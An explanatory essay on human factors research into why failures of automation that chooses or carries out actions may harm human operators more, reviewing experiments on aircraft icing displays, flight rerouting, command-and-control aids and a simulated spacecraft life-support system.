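# Why automation failures cost more when the automation chooses or carries out the action

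## The stages of a decision and the ways automation can fail

Human factors research is the study of how people work with machines, and automation is one of its oldest subjects. Automation is any equipment or software that does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do, such as an autopilot, a car's navigation system, a diagnostic aid in a control room, or a display that guides a surgeon's instruments. A person, such as a pilot, an operator or a nurse, usually supervises the system and has to cope when it goes wrong.

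According to a long-standing claim in the field, how well a person copes when automation fails depends on which part of the work it had taken over. A system that only collects and interprets information leaves its user to decide what to do. A system that also chooses the response, or carries it out, removes more of the work, so it helps more while it is right but is supposed to do more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A plainer name is the routine-failure trade-off. The paper's example is a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. A more automated version should make surgeons faster, more accurate and less burdened while it works, but their performance should suffer more when it errs than it would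 with a less automated one.

Christopher Wickens, the psychologist most closely associated with the claim, set out its steps in a talk that NASA hosted in October 2021. He said that automation helps but can fail, and that when it fails, people may respond badly, which is related to their having lost track of the situation. He then said that more automation brings both larger benefits and larger problems. His last step, a proposal about design, was that more transparent automation can reduce the problems. Hardly anyone would dispute that automation helps and sometimes fails. The contested step is the comparison between systems with more and less automation, which nobody can test without first defining "more automation" and "failure."

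### Four stages

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens published the model that most of this research uses. It divides the work that automation can take over into four stages, which follow the steps a person takes to handle a problem. The care of a patient on a hospital ward shows how the stages fit together.

1. *Information acquisition* is gathering and filtering data. A monitor tracks the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure and sounds an alert when a reading becomes abnormal.
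2. *Information analysis* is working out what the data mean. Software combines the readings with laboratory results and reports that the patient probably has septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that an infection sets off.
3. *Decision selection* is choosing what to do. The software recommends a drug that narrows the blood vessels, at a particular dose. Some papers call this stage action selection.
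4. *Action implementation* is doing it. An infusion pump feeds the drug into a vein at the chosen rate.

A hospital can automate any of these stages without automating the others. Software might only make the diagnosis or only pick the treatment, with a doctor doing the other. An ordinary infusion pump automates only the last stage, delivering the drug at the rate a nurse sets.

In experiments, though, later stages are usually added to earlier ones. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. One version of the computer aid named the fault whenever something broke and left the rest to the student. A second version also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out. The most automated version also performed all the listed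 actions once the student had confirmed. A comparison group had no aid. Students with the most automated version therefore had help with three stages, so any difference between the groups reflects the combined help, and a different experiment would be needed to isolate the effect of automating the action.

The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. *Designing automation for human use*, an article in *Ergonomics*, bases that decision primarily on automation's effects on the person: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the risks that follow from its decisions.

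### Levels within a stage

Two systems can work at the same stage and still differ in how much of it they do. The level of automation is the share of the work within one stage that the system performs, from none to all. The best-known scale of levels is older than the four-stage model. Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and it has ten steps. Four of them, applied to the choice of treatment on the ward, show the range:

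- The software offers several treatments and the doctor picks one.
- The software recommends a single treatment.
- The software starts a treatment after a set delay unless the doctor vetoes it.
- The software chooses a treatment and starts it without consulting anyone.

The scale is about decisions, but its upper steps also involve action implementation, because a system that acts unless vetoed must be able to carry out the action. Moving up the scale can therefore also mean automating the next stage, which readers can easily overlook in experiments described as varying only "level".

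An aid that needs confirmation and one that allows a veto behave differently when the operator is busy elsewhere and does not respond. Manzey and colleagues' most automated aid did nothing until the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan. An earlier aid, which Lorenz and others tested in 2002 on a similar task, went ahead unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time.

The other stages have levels too. In information analysis, a single warning light that comes on for any fault is a low level of automation, and an alarm that names the specific fault is a higher one.

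### Degree of automation

Since systems vary in both stage and level, researchers needed some way to combine the two into "more" and "less". They settled on the degree of automation, the "DOA" of many paper titles. It is an ordering that rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that all else is equal:

- A higher level within a stage is more automation.
- A later stage is more automation.
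- It follows that a system with higher levels and more automated stages has more automation than a system with fewer of both.

Manzey and colleagues use alarms to illustrate both postulates. An alarm that identifies the problem has a higher degree of automation than a simple warning light, according to the postulate about levels. If the alarm also advises on the response, its degree of automation is higher still, according to the postulate about stages.

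The result ranks the systems but does not measure the distance between them, so it cannot show whether the step from warning light to specific alarm is larger or smaller than the step from specific alarm to advice. It also cannot rank some pairs of systems. Suppose one hospital buys software that makes a complete diagnosis on its own but offers nothing on treatment, while another leaves diagnosis to its doctors and buys software that displays a menu of six possible treatments. The diagnostic software ranks higher under the postulate about levels, because it does the whole of its stage, but the menu ranks higher under the postulate about stages. Ranking the two would require a rule for converting between levels and stages, and the proponents of the ordering doubt that anyone can construct one.

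The trade-off therefore gives no prediction for such a pair, even though a buyer may well have to choose between the two. An experiment that compares a menu of options with a single recommendation varies the degree of automation, so its result bears on the trade-off in the broad sense. But both systems are at the decision-selection stage, so the experiment cannot show whether it matters if automation chooses the response instead of only describing the situation.

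### Three failures, and one event that only looks like a failure

Researchers have used the term "automation failure" loosely. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), complain that researchers have explained it so rarely that nobody is sure which failures make a suitable test. Wickens and colleagues list ways a computerised procedure guide in a nuclear control room could fail. It could suggest the wrong steps, leave the operator uninformed about a critical state of the plant, or suddenly stop being available. These failures put quite different demands on the operator, and researchers measure the results differently.

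| Event | What it looks like on the ward | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The software reports septic shock and recommends a drug to raise blood pressure; in fact the patient is bleeding internally | Commission errors: how often people follow the wrong advice |
| Missed case | The patient begins to bleed and the software raises no alert | Omission errors: how often people fail to act because nothing alerted them |
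| Complete breakdown | The software shuts down, and the doctor has to diagnose and treat without it | Take-over performance: how fast and how accurately people do the task by hand |
| Fault in what the person supervises, with the automation working | The patient goes into septic shock and the software correctly reports it | Routine performance: how well person and software together handle the problem |

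Wrong advice is dangerous because the system appears to be working normally. People can catch it only by comparing it with other evidence, so experimenters have to provide that evidence. In the life-support simulation, students could verify most diagnoses by looking at two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then remained visible for ten seconds. Checking therefore took some effort, as it does at work, and experimenters could see from the clicks which readings a student had looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

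The idea of a commission error fits less well when a system acts alone. If software starts the wrong drug without the doctor's approval, the doctor has no advice to follow, and the mistake is letting the pump run, which looks more like an omission. Manzey and colleagues' design avoids this problem because even the most automated aid required confirmation, and confirming a wrong diagnosis is clearly a commission error.

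A missed case gives the person even less to go on than bad advice, which at least puts a statement on the screen that somebody might question. When the software misses the bleeding, the screen looks the same as when there is nothing to report, so the doctor has to notice the problem without help. The doctor must then handle the case by hand, as if the software had broken down. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) therefore studied incorrect advice and missing advice as separate errors, and examined what happens the first time either one occurs after a run in which the automation had always been right.

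When automation breaks down completely, the person has to do the work without it. Most papers call how well they do this "return-to-manual performance". To measure it, experimenters let people work with a reliable aid for a while, then take it away and record the same things as before, such as the time needed to identify a fault or how closely the person keeps a value on target. The natural comparison is with people who have worked by hand throughout. People can't make commission errors in a complete breakdown because there is no advice to follow, so studies of breakdowns don't show whether people would have caught a wrong recommendation.

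The last row of the table causes trouble. People supervise automation in order to look after something else, such as a patient, an aircraft or a power plant, which has faults of its own. The life-support simulation had nine, including blocked valves, leaking valves and a defective sensor. The aid is there because of these faults. The automation fails when the aid identifies the wrong part as faulty. When a valve sticks and the aid correctly reports it, the automation has succeeded, and whatever the student then does counts as routine performance.

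A failure of the automation is easy to confuse with a failure of the equipment it helps people manage, because papers can call both "failure". Wickens and colleagues drew this distinction in reply to a study of nuclear operators in which the critical event was a valve that failed to close. They pointed out that the support system was still working, and that a more automated aid that keeps working might well help people manage a stuck valve better. In their view, good performance in that situation is not evidence against the trade-off.

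It is not always clear, however, whether the automation has failed. If the cuff measuring a patient's blood pressure slips, the diagnostic software can work exactly as designed on a false reading and report the wrong illness. An engineer would locate the fault outside the software, but the doctor still receives wrong advice. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* uses three aviation events to argue that a definition limited to the support system's own failures is too narrow. The useful test here is whether the person receives a correct output, an incorrect one, or none.

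### Situation awareness, complacency and automation bias

Three psychological terms recur in explanations of why people handle these failures badly.

Situation awareness is perceiving the relevant facts of a changing situation, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. A doctor who has it knows that the patient's blood pressure is low, sees that it is still falling despite treatment, and expects a crisis within the hour. Situation awareness differs from general expertise. In their nuclear example, Wickens and colleagues note that an operator can know that a certain valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed.

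Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Someone who rarely checks a system that almost never fails may be using their time sensibly, so a low rate of checking does not prove complacency unless we know how much checking was warranted. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

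Automation bias is letting automated advice replace or outweigh one's own check of the evidence. The term covers two habits. A person may accept the advice without looking at anything else, which is complacency toward an adviser rather than toward a machine being monitored. Or a person may look, find that the evidence contradicts the advice, and follow the advice anyway. Manzey and colleagues add another possibility, that a person calls up the contradictory reading but does not take it in.

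Failure to check seems to be the more common cause of error. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies by Bahner and others in which an aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21% of participants followed in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary readings still followed it. The two rates differ so much that no single rate of commission errors should be treated as true of people in general.

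An experimenter can count commission errors, but automation bias is only one possible explanation for them. A doctor, for example, may examine ambiguous evidence carefully and reasonably agree with software that turns out to be wrong. Writers on AI policy tend to use the term "automation bias" more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which includes most of what human factors researchers would call complacency.

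### The claim in its exact form

The routine-failure trade-off is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The usual explanation for the worse performance is that operators lose situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues base their argument on a meta-analysis of 18 studies.

A larger drop in performance when automation fails does not always mean worse performance during the failure. The image of the falling tree can therefore mislead, because it suggests measuring the length of the fall. Suppose doctors treat 80% of cases correctly with a working early-stage aid and 95% with a working later-stage aid, but 60% when either aid fails. The drop is larger with the later-stage aid, but patients treated during a failure are no worse off. They are worse off only if the stronger claim holds, that performance during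 a failure is lower with the later-stage aid, say 50%.

Later-stage automation can still be the better choice, even if its failures do more harm. Sheridan and Parasuraman argued in 2000 that a designer should weigh the benefits of automation that works against the loss from a failure multiplied by its probability. Suppose two systems fail equally often, with probability *p*, and the later-stage system brings an extra gain *g* whenever it works and an extra loss *l* whenever it fails. The later-stage system is better as long as (1 − *p*) × *g* is greater than *p* × *l*. If failures occur in one case out of a hundred, the extra loss has to be more than 99 times the extra gain before the earlier-stage system is better. The extra loss may be that large for a drug that can kill, but it will not be for a film recommendation.

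"Performance under failure" still lumps together events that the table keeps apart. Once they are separated, the half of the claim that concerns failure turns into two:

- Wrong advice does more damage when it comes from later-stage automation. People who receive a mistaken recommendation make more errors than people who receive only a mistaken diagnosis.
- Later-stage automation leaves people worse at taking over. After a breakdown, people whose system had been choosing or carrying out the actions do the task by hand more slowly or less accurately than people whose system had only described the situation.

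Difficulty taking over from automation and failure to check its recommendations need separate evidence, because either could occur without the other. A doctor whose skills are intact may still approve a bad recommendation without reading it. Another may check every recommendation carefully but, after months of approving treatments, be slow to devise one. Manzey and colleagues expected both effects to grow with the degree of automation. In their first experiment, however, participants had trouble taking over only with the most automated aid, while complacency and automation bias appeared at every degree of automation.

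## Wrong advice: a mistaken recommendation compared with a mistaken description

When the ward's software mistakes internal bleeding for septic shock, it may only report the diagnosis or may recommend the drug. If the claim about wrong advice is right, more doctors will give the drug when the software recommends it than when it only reports the diagnosis. Four experiments published between 1990 and 2007 made roughly this comparison. In aviation research, a status display describes the situation, and a command display recommends a response.

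### Identifying aircraft and choosing targets

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, asked people to identify aircraft with the help of an imperfect aid. Some participants received status information, some received a recommendation and some received both, while a comparison group worked without an aid. When the aid was right, all three versions helped about equally. When it was wrong, performance suffered least among people who had only the status information. People given only status information still have to weigh the possible answers, and may notice that one of them does not fit. Those who received both did worse despite having the same status information, so adding it to a recommendation did not make up for not having to choose an answer themselves.

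Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, compared four automated aids. In a simulated battle, 18 participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information. The other three gave increasing levels of support for the decision itself, and the highest level named a single best choice. The automation was right 80% of the time overall in one condition and 60% in the other.

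People decided faster when the automation was accurate. When it was wrong, they decided less accurately than they did by hand, and Manzey and colleagues, who review the experiment, note that this loss was greatest with the aid that named a single choice. At 80% overall reliability, wrong outputs reduced accuracy more with all three decision aids than with the information aid, but at 60%, they reduced accuracy with information and decision aids alike.

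So the stage of automation mattered most when the aid was usually right. When reliability was low, people lost accuracy with the information aid as well as with the recommendations. Many workplace systems are right far more than 80% of the time, and the gap between the two aids could be wider with those systems if people check recommendations less as the aid's record improves. Two levels of reliability are too few to establish such a trend.

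### Pilots and in-flight icing

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches to landing. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, and the two call for different responses. Pilots usually check for ice by eye, but they cannot always see the tailplane from the cockpit.

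Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), including Sarter, give more details of the set-up in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. The participants were commercial pilots. Eight of the approaches involved ice on the wings, eight involved ice on the tailplane and four involved no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that real ice causes, so a pilot could feel evidence that contradicted the display. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

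Pilots handled the ice better with either display than with none when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that the drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey and colleagues, the pilots' errors came mainly from following the display when physical cues contradicted it.

Bragg and colleagues report that stalls, in which the wing or tailplane loses its lift, occurred at a rate of 30% without a display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. These figures do not separate the status display from the command display, so they show only how much harm a wrong display did. The evidence that a wrong command did more harm than a wrong status comes from Sarter and Schroeder's comparison.

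The same figures suggest that an aid of this quality did more harm than good. If the display was right on 70% of the approaches that these rates describe, pilots with a display would have stalled on about 39% of them, compared with 30% for pilots without one. The display would have to be right about 83% of the time for the two stall rates to be equal. This assumes that pilots would treat a more reliable display as they treated this one. If they checked it less, it would have to be right more often.

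Accounts of the experiment differ on what the command display contained. Manzey and colleagues say it gave both the icing condition and a recommendation. Bragg and colleagues write that pilots received either the location of the ice or the appropriate response, depending on their group. If the second account is right, pilots who saw only a command had no stated diagnosis to compare with the shaking of the controls, and the missing description might explain some of the extra harm. The results for Crocoll and Coury's participants who received both kinds of information make it less likely that this is the whole explanation.

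The advice to designers differs too. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when a pilot has to respond at once and a command may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action. Both conclusions are based on groups of nine pilots.

### Airline pilots choosing a way round a storm

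The fourth experiment shows in more detail what people stop doing when a computer makes the suggestion. For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute an aircraft in flight. The pilots worked with maps of the weather and the airways, and thought aloud as they planned.

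Ten pilots drew their own routes on the map, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes for each. Ten others could also ask the computer for a route, after setting limits on the turbulence and rain they would accept. For the last ten, the computer put a suggested route on the screen as soon as it detected a problem, using limits of no turbulence and no rain. All 30 could draw routes by hand.

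In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. In the second, pilots could pass a storm on either side, but the winds made the northern side quicker. The computer's suggestions were sound in both cases.

| What the pilots did | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a suggestion | Received a suggestion automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: chose the route the computer favoured | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
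| First case: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Second case: chose the quicker northern side | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second case: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second case shows the benefit. Four of the pilots who drew their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map, so they did not realise they would meet headwinds on the southern side.

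In the first case, every pilot went north, but six of the ten who drew their own routes kept further from the storm than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attribute this to the drawing itself. A pilot who plots a route leg by leg has to decide when to turn towards the destination and when to stay north for longer. To decide, the pilot zooms in, sees how close the next leg passes to the storm's forecast position, and starts to wonder whether the forecast is right. Nearly all the pilots who took the computer's route looked at a map of the whole country and concluded that the route was fine. The researchers reject "overreliance" as an explanation because it doesn't account for this difference in what the pilots were looking at. They also admit that they overlooked the forecast's uncertainty themselves when they designed the case.

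The computer's route and the more cautious ones were all reasonable, so the nine acceptances out of ten were not commission errors.

The third case did involve a bad suggestion. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the computer treated the forecast as certain. With its strictest limits, it proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms, which could grow and merge, and passed very close to the forecast position of another. A pilot who allowed light turbulence and rain would get a western route instead. Layton and colleagues expected that some pilots in the automatic group would take the eastern route because the computer had offered it first. Smith, McCoy and Layton wrote in 1997 that the planning system improved average performance at finding fuel-efficient routes but occasionally made some users perform worse when its suggestions were poor.

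That outcome fits the claim, although the comparison differs from the one in the icing study. The pilots who drew their own routes had software that neither suggested a route nor described the weather wrongly, so the experiment compares a wrong recommendation with no recommendation. That comparison is relevant to a designer deciding whether to add recommendations to a planning tool, but it does not show how pilots would have performed with a wrong description.

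### The argument from the remaining human checks

The number of steps a person still has to take between the automation's mistake and the harm can explain these results without relying on any particular theory of attention.

1. The automation makes a mistake, and the person has access to evidence that could reveal it.
2. A mistaken description does no harm by itself. The person first has to accept it and then has to choose a response, and could notice the mistake at either step.
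3. A mistaken recommendation arrives with the choice already made. The person only has to approve it, which leaves one step at which to notice.
4. A mistaken action that the system carries out on its own needs nobody's approval, so no step is left.
5. Each step that a person takes catches some of the mistakes that reach it.

More mistakes get through when the automation works at a later stage, because fewer human steps remain to catch them. Suppose, for illustration, that each human step catches half of the mistakes that reach it. Then 25% of mistaken descriptions lead to a wrong action, compared with 50% of mistaken recommendations and 100% of mistaken actions. If each step catches a share *c* of the mistakes and *n* steps remain, the share that gets through is (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

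A small extension of the model also accounts for the benefit of later-stage automation. People who must choose a response can act wrongly on a correct description, as the pilots did when they flew south into headwinds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each human step turns 5% of correct outputs into wrong actions, and that people who catch a mistake always correct it.

| Who does what | Mistakes that get through | Correct outputs that survive | Right actions if the aid is right 70% of the time | Right actions if the aid is right 95% of the time |
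|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation describes, person chooses (two human steps) | 25% | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| Automation recommends, person approves (one human step) | 50% | 95% | 82% | 93% |
| Automation acts alone (no human step) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 95% |

Each additional stage of automation improves results when the aid is right and worsens them when it is wrong (the routine-failure trade-off). Which design produces the most right actions depends on the aid's reliability. At 70%, the description is best and the system that acts alone is worst, but the order is reversed at 95%. Wrong actions all count equally in the table, so a designer who considers one kind of mistake much worse than the others could still prefer the description at 95%.

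The size of the effect also depends on how well people check. If each step catches only 10% of mistakes, 81% of mistaken descriptions and 90% of mistaken recommendations get through, so people do badly with either design. If each step catches 90%, the figures are 1% and 10%, which makes a mistaken recommendation ten times as likely to get through as a mistaken description. The relative difference between the two designs should therefore be largest among people who check carefully.

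### Where the argument breaks down

The 25% figure holds only if the second step catches half of the mistakes the first missed, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

A wrong diagnosis can determine the treatment. A doctor who believes that the patient has septic shock will choose a drug that raises blood pressure, because that is a correct treatment for septic shock, and nothing about choosing the drug reveals the bleeding. In that case the doctor catches no mistakes at the second step, 50% of mistaken descriptions get through, and the description is no safer than the recommendation.

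The other reason is that people differ. If half of all doctors checked everything and half checked nothing, each step measured by itself would catch half of the mistakes. But every mistake that got past the first step would have reached a doctor who checks nothing, so it would get past the second step too. Again, 50% would get through both steps.

So the protection that a description offers depends on whether choosing a response makes the person look at fresh evidence. The pilots who drew their own routes had to look, because they could not plot the next leg without seeing how near it came to the storm. In the icing simulator, the response followed much more directly from the diagnosis. A pilot who believes a display that reports ice on the tailplane will respond to ice on the tailplane, and selecting that response is unlikely to reveal that the ice is on the wings. This may partly explain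 why the wrong status display also left pilots worse off than no display. The wrong command display still did more damage, so the pilots who had to choose for themselves must have kept some protection.

The model also treats approval as a check of fixed quality, but that quality can change with the design. Manzey and colleagues report that operators with the veto-based aid that Lorenz and others tested spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than operators whose aid only recommended actions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people relax as automation does more. They caution against drawing firm conclusions, because the veto put the two groups under different time pressure and practice had strong effects. Still, an operator who knows that the system is about to act may have more reason to check its diagnosis than one who has to carry out each step by hand.

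When automation carries out a mistaken action, no person checks it first, but someone may still be able to prevent the harm. For example, a nurse who sees a patient's blood pressure changing strangely can stop an infusion pump. The figure of 100% is therefore too high for actions that people can notice and reverse, though it is right for actions that nobody can undo.

### The same wrong diagnosis from three aids

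A result from the experiment with the simulated life-support system in Berlin seems to contradict the claim. When the aid named the wrong fault at one point, Manzey and colleagues found that 42.9% of students followed it if the aid only diagnosed faults, 50% if it also listed the actions to take, and 35.7% if it also carried them out after confirmation. The share was lowest with the most automated aid, but the differences were not statistically significant.

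With 56 students in four groups, these percentages correspond to six, seven and five students out of 14. Groups this small can reveal only a very large difference. By a standard exact test, 12 of the 14 students using an aid would have had to follow it for the result to differ significantly from six out of 14. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect of the degree of automation. But the differences are not in the predicted direction, so they do not support the claim even weakly.

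The kind of error the aid made matters more than the sample size. All three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, and every student could test it against the same readings. A student who accepted the diagnosis had little further chance to discover the mistake, because the repair to order from the menu followed from the fault the aid had named. Students who planned the repair themselves had an extra step, but the wrong diagnosis had already determined its outcome. On the argument from remaining checks, the three groups should have done about equally badly, and they did.

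The result counts against a broader claim that people become less careful about everything an aid tells them as it takes over more of the work. If that were true, students whose aid planned and carried out the repair would have accepted its false diagnosis more readily than students whose aid only diagnosed, but in this experiment they did not. The loss was greater with more automated aids in the battle simulation and the icing study, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

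A recommendation can also be wrong when the diagnosis is right. The ward's software might correctly report septic shock and then recommend ten times the proper dose. An aid that only gives a diagnosis cannot make that mistake. Adding recommendations could therefore make people accept false diagnoses more readily and introduce mistakes that the system could not make before. The Berlin experiment found no sign of the first effect and did not test for the second. Testing the second would require an aid that names the fault correctly but proposes the wrong repair, and a comparison group that receives only the same correct diagnosis.

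## Taking over by hand after the automation stops

When the ward's software shuts down, the doctor has no advice to check and must diagnose and treat the patient alone. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed as well. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the ocean.

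Taking over involves noticing that something is wrong, working out what to do, and doing it by hand. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another, and the experiments measure different ones. For instance, if an experimenter announces that the aid is gone, participants don't have to notice the failure themselves. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement between the results below.

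The experiments also differ in whom they compare. Comparing people who have used an aid with people who never had one shows whether automation harms take-over performance at all. Under the routine-failure trade-off, the harm should also grow with the degree of automation, and testing that requires comparing people whose aids had different degrees of automation.

### Slower decisions without the expert system

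*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines how people take over decision-making when automation fails. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, and varied how much control participants kept. The system then failed, and participants had to navigate without it.

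People took longer to make decisions after the automation stopped. Their situation awareness was also lower under automation, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely reason is a shift from active to passive work, because people take in less when they review a machine's choices than when they make the choices themselves. They also found that how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they kept.

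According to Manzey and colleagues, the largest delay came after people used what Endsley and Kiris called a "consensual" expert system. Manzey and colleagues liken this system to their own most automated aid, which carried out its plan once the user agreed to it. By that comparison, the system both chose the action and performed it, and the person only gave consent.

A delay like this matters more in some jobs than in others. Taking a little longer to pick a route barely affects a driver, but a pilot in a stall may have no time to spare.

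### Keeping the oxygen steady by hand

The Berlin life-support experiment, in which three different aids gave students the same wrong diagnosis, also tested how students did once the aids were gone. Each student worked by hand both before and after using an aid, which makes it easier to see what people lose.

The 56 engineering students each attended two sessions of four and a half hours. In the first session, they learned the system and passed a test on it. The second had five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults that the researchers had matched for type and difficulty. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. In the next three, 42 students had one of the three aids and the other 14 continued by hand. In the last block, everyone worked by hand again.

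When a fault set off an alarm, the student had to identify the cause and order a repair. During the 60-second repair, the most automated aid kept the damaged part of the system, such as the oxygen supply, within its limits. Students using the other two aids had to do this by hand. As side tasks, students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

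While the aids worked, they helped, and the most automated one helped most.

| While the aid was working correctly | Aid diagnosed the fault | Aid also recommended actions | Aid also carried them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

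All three aids raised the share of correct diagnoses from 81–86% in the first block to about 100%. Students without an aid reached 91% with practice. Students with the most automated aid also remembered the carbon dioxide readings better and reported the largest fall in workload.

The advantage in oxygen control is unsurprising, since only the most automated aid helped with it. The faster fault identification is more puzzling, because all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Students with the most automated aid accepted the diagnosis almost eight seconds sooner, which Manzey and colleagues link to the students spending less time checking it. Some of the gain in routine performance may therefore have come from less checking.

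Having a computer diagnose 18 faults for them did not measurably harm students' ability to diagnose faults themselves. When they worked without the aids in the last block, their accuracy did not differ significantly by which aid they had used, and all three groups identified faults faster than they had in the first block.

The harm appeared in how well students controlled the oxygen. Students whose aid had only diagnosed, or had diagnosed and recommended actions, did this considerably better in the last block than in the first. Students whose aid had carried out the actions got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues combined the two groups that had improved and compared their change with the third group's. The difference was just significant at the 5% level.

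The researchers call these indications weak, with good reason. The result depends on merging two groups, although merging them makes sense because neither aid helped with control. They also lost the oxygen data of one student in the diagnosis group and three in the recommendation group because of technical problems.

The third group also probably did not lose a skill. During the three middle blocks, students with the less automated aids had to control the system through 18 repairs of a minute each. That gave them at least 18 minutes of practice at the task on which the researchers later tested them, while students with the most automated aid had none. The third group's result may mainly show that they did not improve because they had no practice. Manzey and colleagues describe it as an adverse effect on the development of the skill. The effect could be smaller for an experienced operator,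 who has already learned to control the system, or it could take the form of slow forgetting, which a session of a few hours cannot reveal.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) also studied tired operators, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*. They compared an aid limited to information analysis with one that went beyond it. With the more automated aid, operators did better at routine work but worse when they had to take over, as the trade-off predicts.

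### An aid that left people better prepared

An earlier experiment on nearly the same task seems to have had the opposite result. In *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) tested a low level of automation that offered only a computerised guide to finding faults, along with more automated aids. One of these diagnosed faults and recommended actions, and another also performed the actions unless the operator vetoed them. Manzey and colleagues report that after a complete breakdown, operators who had used the veto aid took over better than those whose aid only recommended actions.

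Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the time operators saved by not having to carry out the recovery themselves, which they used to examine the system and assess the fault. The researchers conclude that designers worried about lost situation awareness need not always choose less automation. Automating routine work can improve operators' understanding, provided the display makes information easy to look up.

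The explanation is plausible, but the Berlin students with the most automated aid spent less time on checking, despite having time to spare. The timing of the two aids may account for the difference. The Berlin aid started the repair as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis, so students had a reason to confirm quickly. The veto aid waited for a fixed interval whatever the operator did, so operators gained nothing by hurrying and could use the time to look at the readings. If that is right, the better take-over came from the enforced pause, and a designer could add a pause to a less automated aid too.

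The unequal time pressure and strong practice effects that make the checking times in this experiment hard to interpret affect the take-over result too.

There is some doubt about the result, because Manzey and colleagues describe it in two different ways. In their introduction, they cite it as evidence that more automation can help people take over. In their discussion, they cite the same experiment as agreeing with their own, and as showing that medium levels of automation help people keep manual skills. Both statements could be true if the veto aid left operators better at diagnosing faults but worse at controlling the system by hand. The two experiments would then conflict much less than they appear to.

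### Planning ahead and missing the present

Kaber and Endsley tested a much finer division of labour, with ten levels of automation. They split the work into monitoring the situation, generating possible strategies, selecting one and implementing it. At each level, the person, the computer or both handled each function.

Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes of various sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for boxes that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so students had to decide which to tackle first. In two ten-minute trials, the automation handed back control three times at random, for one minute each time. In two other trials, the researchers froze the screen and asked questions to measure situation awareness.

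Students recovered better from these interruptions when their level of automation had kept them involved in implementation, for example by having them pick targets one at a time. They took longer to regain control, and dealt with fewer targets, after working at levels that let them queue targets for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that queuing drew their attention to future targets and away from what was happening when the computer stopped. Similarly, a nurse who has programmed an evening's infusions might be thinking about the next patient when the pump breaks down.

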